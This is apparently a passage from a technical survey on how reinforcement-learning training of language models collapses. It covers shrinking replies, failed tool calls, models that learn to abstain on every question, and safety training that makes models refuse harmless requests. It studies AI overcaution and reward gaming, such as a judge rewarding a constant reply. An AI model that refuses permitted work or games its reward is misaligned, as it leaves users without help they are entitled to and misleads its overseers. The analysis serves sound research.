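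The average reply shrank from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps, mostly in the first 20. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC competition problems. The model's output was far from constant, since it still solved nearly half of MATH-500. The team chose this problem because training on it did harm, so the run shows that a drop in reply length can give an early warning, but not how often it does.

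Reply length alone doesn't reliably show whether a model is collapsing. Wang and colleagues saw reasoning get shorter in all eight of the training runs they plotted, including a Sokoban run with the filter, so efficient reasoning and template collapse can look alike on a chart of reply length. Some collapsing models write longer replies, as happened with several of the rewards for certainty.

A sharp drop is a good reason to read a few dozen replies and run the in-batch test. If a model judge supplies the reward, the team can also take the model's most common reply and have the judge grade it on every question in the batch. If that reply's average reward is about the same as the model's, the judge is rewarding a constant reply.

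### Tool-use runs that end in a stop marker

Agents that use tools can collapse to even shorter outputs. Language models use special tokens to start and end a tool call and to end their turn. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In the collapsed runs, the models either opened a tool call and immediately ended their turn, or ended their turn without writing anything.

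Unlike "Thought process:", this output did not satisfy the grader, which gave a positive reward only for completing the whole task. The reward dropped suddenly while the KL divergence spiked. Hao and colleagues found that training had made the special tokens far too likely, but they did not establish what started this. Once every attempt fails in the same way, every group has zero variance and the collapse persists.

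Qwen2.5-1.5B at first produced valid tool calls and ordinary text. Stray or unclosed markers then began to appear in its text, and later empty outputs took over. A simple parser can count the stray markers, which gives the team a chance to stop the run before the model collapses completely.

The models kept their underlying ability. Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed Qwen2.5-1.5B on another benchmark, ACEBench. It scored 0% when the prompts used the training format but 24.8% in ACEBench's own format, close to the 26.0% it had scored before training. Testing a failed model in a second format can show whether the damage is limited to the training format.

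The most reliable remedy was to alternate reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions to the tasks the model had failed:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| Alternating the two | 20.0% | 23.3% |

Supervised training before reinforcement learning only delayed the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B. Alternating the two prevented collapse in both models but made Qwen2.5-1.5B more dependent on the training format. Its score in ACEBench's own format fell to 8.8%, compared with 24.8% for the model that had collapsed.

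## Rewarding "I don't know": models that stop answering

The judge in the "Thought process:" run accepted a fixed reply by mistake. Some teams reward a fixed reply on purpose, because they want a language model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. A model trained this way can end up declining every question, including those it gets right when it has to answer. (Refusals on safety grounds have a different cause, and the next section covers them.)

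### The scoring rule and Chow's threshold

Most training on questions with known answers scores a correct answer 1 and anything else 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so a model does best by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this grading is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. It recommends penalising wrong answers, giving some credit for abstaining and telling the model how answers will be scored.

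A common version of the rule gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As with the agents that could act or wait, but with no cost per attempt, a model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

This is Chow's threshold, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a classifier should decline a case. It is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 3 and 0.9 for λ = 9. If a model is 80% sure of an answer, giving that answer earns 0.6 on average when λ = 1 and 0.2 when λ = 3. When λ = 9, answering loses 1.0 on average, so the model should abstain.

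Stating the penalty in the prompt, without any training, has had little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of more than 36 public models scored below zero at λ = 1 on AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. Those models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, whereas a model that always abstained would score zero. Released models therefore don't usually abstain on every question, though training under the new rule could lead them to do so.

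### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The fixed rule in the table uses λ = 1.

| Training | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows abstaining | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Fixed rule | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
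| KARL's two-stage method | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The fixed rule halved the number of correct answers, although the model could have learned to give many more. Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were common early in training. If a model gives seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", with rewards of −1 for each wrong answer and 0 for the abstention, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. The abstention would get the same +2.65 even if its reward were only slightly higher than a wrong answer's.

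Such groups also arise on questions that the model partly knows. If it is right 10% of the time, the probability that seven attempts all fail is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Abstaining is the better choice at that success rate, but a model that abstains loses the practice that could raise the rate. In one setting with batches of 64 questions, a model came to abstain on every question, so every group had zero variance and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

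Their remedy makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one answer in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Used alone, this reward still favours abstention early in training, so the first stage uses the ordinary reward (1 for correct, 0 otherwise) on half the questions. Under the ordinary reward, groups without a correct answer have no effect. The second stage uses the new reward on every question.

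The reward mixture affects both abstention and accuracy. When the whole first stage used the ordinary reward, Llama-3.1-8B stopped abstaining. The second stage could not restore abstention, because the model no longer produced any to reinforce. With no ordinary reward, the model abstained on 50.0% of questions and got 36.0% right, compared with 40.6% abstained and 42.7% right for the even mixture.

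The two-stage method no longer follows Chow's threshold. With eight samples, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing at least one correct answer, in which case abstaining earns −1. The fixed rule also looks better when scored by its own standard. On Qwen2.5-7B it earns 11.9 − 5.1 = 6.8 points per 100 questions, compared with 2.1 for the two-stage method and −21.5 before training. On Llama-3.1-8B the two-stage method scores higher, 26.0 to 23.4. Whether 83% abstention counts as a failure therefore depends partly on how bad a wrong answer really is.

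### Why the KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty should in principle resist this drift, since the starting model answers most questions. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail.

Suppose a model first decides whether to answer, and a score v sets the probability of answering, a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If the model would be right with probability q, answering earns m = q − (1 − q)λ on average. The two forces on v are

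reward: a(1 − a) × m

KL penalty: −a(1 − a) × β(v − v₀),

where v₀ is the starting score and β is the strength of the penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.106 when the model answers 88% of the time and 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. The reward that could bring answers back and the penalty that should pull the model towards its starting point therefore fade together.

This would be harmless if each question had its own v. The score would settle at v₀ + m/β, and with a small β the model would answer the questions worth answering and skip the rest. It does harm when questions share a score. With λ = 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.82. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is q = 0.9 on half the questions and q = 0.2 on the other half. The average reward for answering is 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second, or −1.475 overall. Training therefore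 lowers the shared score, and the model stops answering even the questions it would get right nine times out of ten.

The proof needs three conditions to hold at once:

- **Answering everything loses points.** The model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- **Questions share the decision.** The choice to answer depends on a few common parameters and on a signal with a limited range, so the model is slow to learn to treat known and unknown questions differently.
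- **Abstaining is an action.** The model chooses during training whether to answer, and receives a reward for that choice.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse.

The average reward gives no warning of the collapse because it keeps rising, which looks like steady progress on a chart. It approaches zero, the score of a model that abstains on every question, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. If the reward is −0.10 at step 1,000, it will be about −0.05 at step 2,000. In the example, answering only the well-known half would earn 0.225 per question.

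### How group normalisation changes the penalty

When answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, dividing by the group's standard deviation has the same effect as setting λ to 1, whatever its actual value, and moves the threshold to 0.5 (see the section on reward design). Che and colleagues show how this can undo the rule for abstaining.

Suppose λ is 4.5 and the model would answer a question correctly 70% of the time. Under the rule, it should abstain, and training pushes it toward abstaining while answers are common. When answers become rarer than about one per group, training pushes it back toward answering, because a lone answer is right more often than wrong. The answer rate on such questions then settles near one per group, so the group size determines how often the model takes a risk that λ was meant to prevent.

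Filtering out zero-variance groups, as *DAPO* does, doesn't prevent the collapse. It makes each training step more effective but requires proportionally more samples per step, so the expected reward gradient per sampled answer stays the same.

### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model had to start with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the team could read the probability of answering directly. They mixed questions the model knew well with questions it mostly got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing policy. The training method did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse.

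On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the team forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout, so it had not forgotten the answers.

A control removed the reward signal from the badly known questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions. The median stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. Losses on questions that the model didn't know had therefore made it stop answering questions that it did know. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the gradient of the KL penalty on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

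A single run of the 7B model also collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It then partly recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions that it knew. The theory allows for recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long, and the smaller model showed no sign of it in 8,000 steps.

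The control strongly supports the mechanism in this setting, but the setting is narrow. Both models belong to one family, and the team built the data mix to meet the first condition. The first token determined whether a model refused, whereas ordinary models can reason before declining. The experiments don't show how often a typical training run meets the three conditions.

### When the same rule works

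In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with λ = 1 to train Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from CRAG, with retrieved documents to read. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%.

Before training, the model was right on 53% of the questions it chose to answer, slightly above the threshold of 0.5, so the first condition for collapse did not clearly hold. Che and colleagues explain the result similarly. Wei and colleagues also point to groups that contain both abstentions and correct answers. These groups discourage abstaining, and their abstention rate fell during training.

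Average accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, the break-even accuracy rose to 0.75, well above what the model achieved. Yet the model abstained on only 33.7% of questions. One possible reason is that the retrieved documents often make it clear whether they contain the answer, so the model can easily identify which questions to skip.

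*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper change on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r that the team varied. Answering therefore earns more on average than "I don't know" when accuracy is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even accuracy | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen3-4B abstains |
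|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Without the option to abstain, Granite was right 46.8% of the time and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the break-even accuracy passed its average accuracy, while Qwen's average accuracy was above every break-even value in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, which is enough to establish a jump from 7% to 78% but not differences of a few points.

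In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 100 steps on grade-school mathematics, with runs on both sides of the predicted boundary. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering breaks even at λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

| λ | Break-even accuracy | Abstains after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
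| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

The third run kept answering, although answering lost points at the start. Its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still giving answers. At λ = 9.38 accuracy also improved, to between 77% and 80%, but it needed to reach 90% for answering to gain points. The outcome of a run above the boundary thus depends on whether the model learns to answer accurately enough before it learns not to answer.

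The abstentions did not follow Chow's rule for individual problems. At λ = 9.38, the model declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the two lowest penalties, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. Both results are consistent with the model making largely the same decision, to answer or to abstain, across problems.

A team can therefore estimate the risk before training by comparing the model's accuracy on the training questions with λ/(1 + λ). If accuracy is below that threshold, the team can raise the penalty gradually, as is done for agents that learn to do nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule, with a generous reward first and a stricter one later. It worked on logic problems, but they did not try it on abstention.

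Even a severe drop in answers can reverse. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with several values of λ. At λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on the hard ones stayed above 95%. At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. How often a model still answers gives some idea of whether it will recover. When a model answers 3% of the time, 39% of groups of 16 still contain at least one answer. In Che and colleagues' collapsed runs, where the probability of answering was 0.002%, only 0.03% of groups would.

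### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues' repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the system replaces an answer with "I don't know" when c is below Chow's threshold. Changing the cost of an error then means changing one number, with no further training.

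If the model is right with probability q, the push on its reported confidence c is 2(q − c), which is zero only when c equals q. If a model reports 0.01 on questions that it gets right 90% of the time, the push is 1.78, so training does not get stuck at very low confidence.

The weight α has to be above 1. Without the first term, a model whose confidence is accurate gets an average score of 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 and 1 at q = 0. It could get a perfect score by giving the same wrong answer to every question and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the average score is 1.39 at q = 0.3 and 1 at q = 0, so the model scores higher when it gets some answers right.

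In three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2, coverage (the share of questions the model answers) rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05. These runs avoided collapse, but they are weak evidence of good confidence estimates. If the accuracy and error figures refer to the same questions, always reporting a confidence of 0.69 would give an error of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21, about the same as the smaller model's 0.22. The team also read the confidence from the model's internal state with a linear classifier, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

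Two other studies got better results by rewarding abstention directly than by using stated confidence. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher at every nonzero penalty than a model trained to state its confidence. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports more correct answers at lower error rates than with a threshold on stated confidence. Arora and colleagues' confidence baseline corresponds to α = 1, the borderline case in Che and colleagues' analysis, so their results don't show how a higher weight would perform.

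Arora and colleagues keep abstention as an action but change the objective to

(1 − c) ln(probability of success) + c ln(1 − probability of error),

where c now sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the gradient does not vanish when the model almost always abstains. They compared this with ordinary methods in a maze where an agent could reach a goal for a reward of 1 or a nearby safe square for a smaller one. With GRPO and a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, the agent went only to that square within a few updates. With a closely related method, every reward of 0.3 or more had this effect, while at 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square. The new objective worked across a much wider range.

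Compared with rewarding success alone, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers on AIME problems from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. However, the algorithm estimates the gradient from groups of samples, and if every sample in a group abstains, they all get the same weight and the update is zero, as in GRPO. So although the method can keep a model from collapsing, it can't get a model that always abstains to start answering again.

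*TIAR* by Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) has a similar limit. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that were correct. This discourages abstaining on easy questions and encourages it on hard ones. It beat the fixed rule on 17 of 31 test sets, a small gain, after a single training run of 20 steps. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, p̂ is 0 and the adjustment is +1, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. When no sample contains an answer, p̂ is undefined and the method changes nothing.

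### Coverage and forced answers

To detect this collapse, the team needs to log how often the model answers held-out questions that it could answer before training. Error rates can't reveal the collapse, because a model that never answers makes no errors. A second set of questions, which the model could not answer before training, shows whether it abstains selectively. In Mohamadi and colleagues' recovered run, the model abstained on 10% of the easier puzzles and more than 95% of the hard ones.

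Choosing the answerable questions takes many samples per question. A question that the model gets right eight times out of eight could still have a true success rate of 69%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. To establish with the same confidence that the rate is above 82%, the threshold for λ = 4.5, the model needs at least 15 correct answers out of 15, and for a threshold of 90% it needs 29 out of 29. Che and colleagues used 256 samples per question.

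A forced-answer test separates two possible causes of low coverage. The team removes the option to abstain, for example by blocking the refusal token or changing the prompt, and measures accuracy on the same questions. If forced accuracy is still high, the model can still answer correctly but abstains when allowed to. If forced accuracy has also fallen, training has damaged the model's ability, and a gentler penalty alone will not restore it. Because a changed prompt can affect accuracy by itself, the team should run the same test on the starting model.

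The two measurements also show how many points the model loses by abstaining. With λ = 4.5 and a forced accuracy of 95%, each "I don't know" loses an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725 points. If forced accuracy is below 82%, abstaining scores better on average, so low coverage on those questions is the correct behavior under the scoring rule.

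## Safety training: models that refuse harmless requests

Some safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model trained on one can be rewarded for refusing every request, whereas saying "I don't know" is rewarded only when the model would probably have been wrong. Suppose a safety test has 500 harmful requests and gives a point for each reply without dangerous content. A model that answers ordinary questions well but helps with 20 of the harmful requests scores 96%, while a model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything scores 100%.

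If the training reward measures only whether a model refuses harmful requests, refusing everything earns the highest possible reward. Once the model refuses every harmful request, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it gets no training signal to help with harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal.

Chatbots trained on human ratings have had this problem from the start. In 2022 Anthropic described early assistants that evaded questions that were only controversial, because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful ones. Its next method, Constitutional AI, trained the model to explain its objections instead. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) became the best-known case of over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) recount in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that when asked how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a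 program, the model declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 200 harmful ones. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts, including a Hard-1K subset that strong models often refused. On the 80,000-prompt set, Al Hasan and Biswas measured refusal rates of 10.4% for Llama-2-7B, 11.1% for Llama-3-8B and 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

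### Scoring both sides together

A two-sided test pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look alike. A simple joint score is

share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered − 1.

This is balanced accuracy, rescaled so that a model that ignores the request gets zero. If a model refuses a fraction r of all requests at random, the score is r + (1 − r) − 1 = 0 for any r. With the prompt counts of XSTest, four imaginary models would score as follows:

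| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 250 (0%) | 0 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 of 200 (0%) | 250 of 250 (100%) | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 100 of 200 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 0 |
| Refuses selectively | 190 of 200 (95%) | 225 of 250 (90%) | 0.85 |

Some studies use F1 instead, which depends on which class they treat as positive. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) treats answering as positive, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats refusing as positive. On its 313 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a model that refuses everything would score 0.56, higher than two of the study's six starting models, which scored 0.48 and 0.45.

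The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas measured both sides for more than 20 open models. Its harmful side counts any safe reply as a success, whether or not the model refused. These are four of the results on OR-Bench, with the joint score added:

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful complied with | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.89 |
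| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0.70 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 0.48 |

Airavata shows that a model can refuse many requests and still be unsafe, and Qwen shows that a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas call refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones independent failures, because their correlation across models is −0.032. But without Airavata, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.38, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with fewer harmful ones.

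The audit used two language models as judges. The over-refusal rates they measured agreed closely across models (a correlation of 0.990), but the harmful-compliance rates did not (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, the harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other.

The audit's XSTest refusal rates are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the refusals were divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless ones. If so, Llama-2-7B refused 17.6% of the harmless prompts, not the published 9.8%.

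### Full and partial refusals

A model can also refuse in part, for example by giving general background but withholding the steps. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted partial refusals separately on OR-Bench Hard-1K, where every prompt is harmless. They compared three models: an untreated one, one given ordinary safety fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless requests, and one modified with their own method, which adds network components that specialise in safety.

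| Training | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised full refusals from 26% to 40%, even though nearly half of its examples were harmless. UpSafe°C seems to avoid most of this damage when only full refusals are counted, but it gave hardly more full answers than ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage therefore depends on how useful the partial refusals are. These had a median length of 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for full refusals, and some may have answered the harmless reading of the question.

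A reply labelled as a partial refusal isn't always a sign of caution. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) labelled replies by hand and put anything ambiguous in this category, including a model's statement that it didn't know a fictional character's passport number. For Llama-3.3, they found 2.0% full and 3.4% partial refusals on harmless prompts, so the ambiguous category made up most of the 5.4% total.

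### How refusal spreads

If every training example ends in a refusal, a model that always refuses fits the data perfectly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests as harmless ones, keeping most of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. The model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training and 100% afterwards.

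**Surface triggers.** A model that refuses everything would also reach that 100%, so the result can't show what this model had learned. Looser rewrites are more informative. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, the model refused 71% of the close rewrites and 45% of the loosest. Refusal therefore depended partly on how closely a harmless request resembled the harmful training data. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal trigger" for the harmless wording that remains once the harmful intent is removed.

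Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread with gradients. When training makes a refusal more likely for a harmful request x, the change for another request x′ is roughly

change in refusal probability for x′ ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how similarly the two requests affect the model's weights. If K is large, one update raises refusal on both. In their measurements, K between harmful and harmless look-alike prompts was high at the start of safety training and stayed high.

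They also tracked three prompts while fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B: one about terminating people the user dislikes, one about eliminating jobs at a company, and one about how hurricanes form. The refusal probability rose together for the first two, and it reached about 10% even for the hurricane question in the early and middle stages of training. This is only one ordinary prompt in one model, but it suggests that the refusal probability on harmless prompts is worth logging, since it takes little compute to measure and can rise before the model refuses anything.

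**The first few tokens.** A language model writes each token in light of the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but" will usually go on to refuse. Kim and Kim tested whether such stock openings cause over-refusal. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the harmful requests the same and changing only the replies. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

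| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% | 2% |
| Reason, then a stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Moving the same refusal from the beginning of the response to the end raised the model's answer rate on harmless prompts from 39% to 60%. A reason that names the action, such as counterfeiting money, worked best, probably because, unlike a stock sentence, it fits only one kind of request. Llama's small rises in compliance with harmful requests could be due to chance, but Mistral-7B showed a similar rise, from 0% to 6%, when it was trained on reasons alone.

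Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in their activations. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. If many kinds of request share one refusal signal, training a model to refuse a few of them can strengthen that signal for the rest. The shared score in the last section had a similar effect when it stopped a model from answering questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

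The models may still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that the classifiers for a few middle layers separated the two well. Over-refusal may therefore come more from poor use of this information in deciding whether to refuse than from a lack of it.

### Matched harmless examples

An obvious remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the safety training data. Xue and colleagues found that the choice of requests matters more than their number. They compared about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. The table shows the results on JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones, and adds the joint score.

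| Training | Harmless data | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Supervised | General | 0% | 96% | 0.04 |
| Supervised | Trigger-matched | 3% | 56% | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 0% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | Trigger-matched | 5% | 18% | 0.77 |

Supervised training on the general data brought the model close to total collapse. It refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. With the matched data, it refused 1%. Judged only on harmful requests, the model trained on the general data would have looked better.

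The harmless data has to match the triggers closely. When the team built it from looser rewrites of the triggers, refusals on a set of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55% and then to 60%. Matched data also led the model trained by reinforcement learning to answer more harmful requests, 25% of another set compared with 8% when it was trained with general data. The study counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it would have missed replies that avoided the question in other words.

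Lu, Xu and colleagues add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. They report less over-refusal while keeping the safety gains. The added stage trained on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, which the study also used as a test, so the results on its other benchmarks are better evidence.

### Mined hard cases

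Safety training can also focus on requests the model handles badly. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 replies from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training. They kept the 2,388 jailbreaks that worked on some attempts but not all, and trained the model on its own safe replies to the hardest half. In other runs, they alternated either these hard cases or a random half of the 2,388 with harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks.

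| Training data | Jailbreaks that worked | Jailbreak-like harmless refused | Ordinary harmless refused | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 0.66 |
| Hard cases | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 0.14 |
| Hard cases and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 0.46 |
| Random cases and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0.62 |

The joint score in this table combines the first two columns of results. None of the trained models beats the original on this score, because it counts a successful jailbreak and a needless refusal as equally bad, which most developers would not do. Suppose instead that one successful jailbreak is as bad as w needless refusals, and that jailbreak attempts and harmless requests are equally common. The original model is then the best of the four if w is below about 2. The model trained on random cases with harmless prompts is best for w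 between 2 and 7, the one trained on hard cases with harmless prompts is best between 7 and 12, and the one trained on hard cases alone is best above 12.

A control run trained the same model for the same time on harmless prompts only. Refusals of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts rose to 32%, compared with 84% after training on hard cases, so the harmful training data caused most of the increase. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, refused more often, at 90% with hard cases alone and 66% with harmless prompts mixed in.

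### Safe completions

These remedies still train the model to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI's safe completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, grade the content of the reply instead. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that explains the risks or suggests a legal alternative also counts as helpful.

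Suppose a user asks for the exact wiring and current needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the numbers but points to the safety standards and licensed suppliers might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Refusing everything is safe but earns little reward, especially on harmless requests, where a full answer could earn 1. If the two scores were added instead, the bare refusal would earn 1.1, slightly more than the dangerous answer's 1.0.

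The product can still reward some constant replies. A fixed paragraph of polite safety advice would earn some reward if the helpfulness grader overrated it, so that grader needs the same audit with fixed replies as any other judge.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version gave safer replies to requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Among safe replies, the safe-completion version scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless requests and more than one point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones.

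Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores lowest and the kind of redirection rewarded in the new training scores higher. The human ratings are stronger evidence, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

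The biology test is the most relevant to over-refusal. Most of its 620 prompts were risky to answer in full, but some only looked dangerous. The two versions were equally safe, and the new one was about half a point more helpful. OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5, but GPT-5 differs from its predecessor o3 in many other ways, so comparing those two models gives weaker evidence about the method.

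### Filters in front of the model

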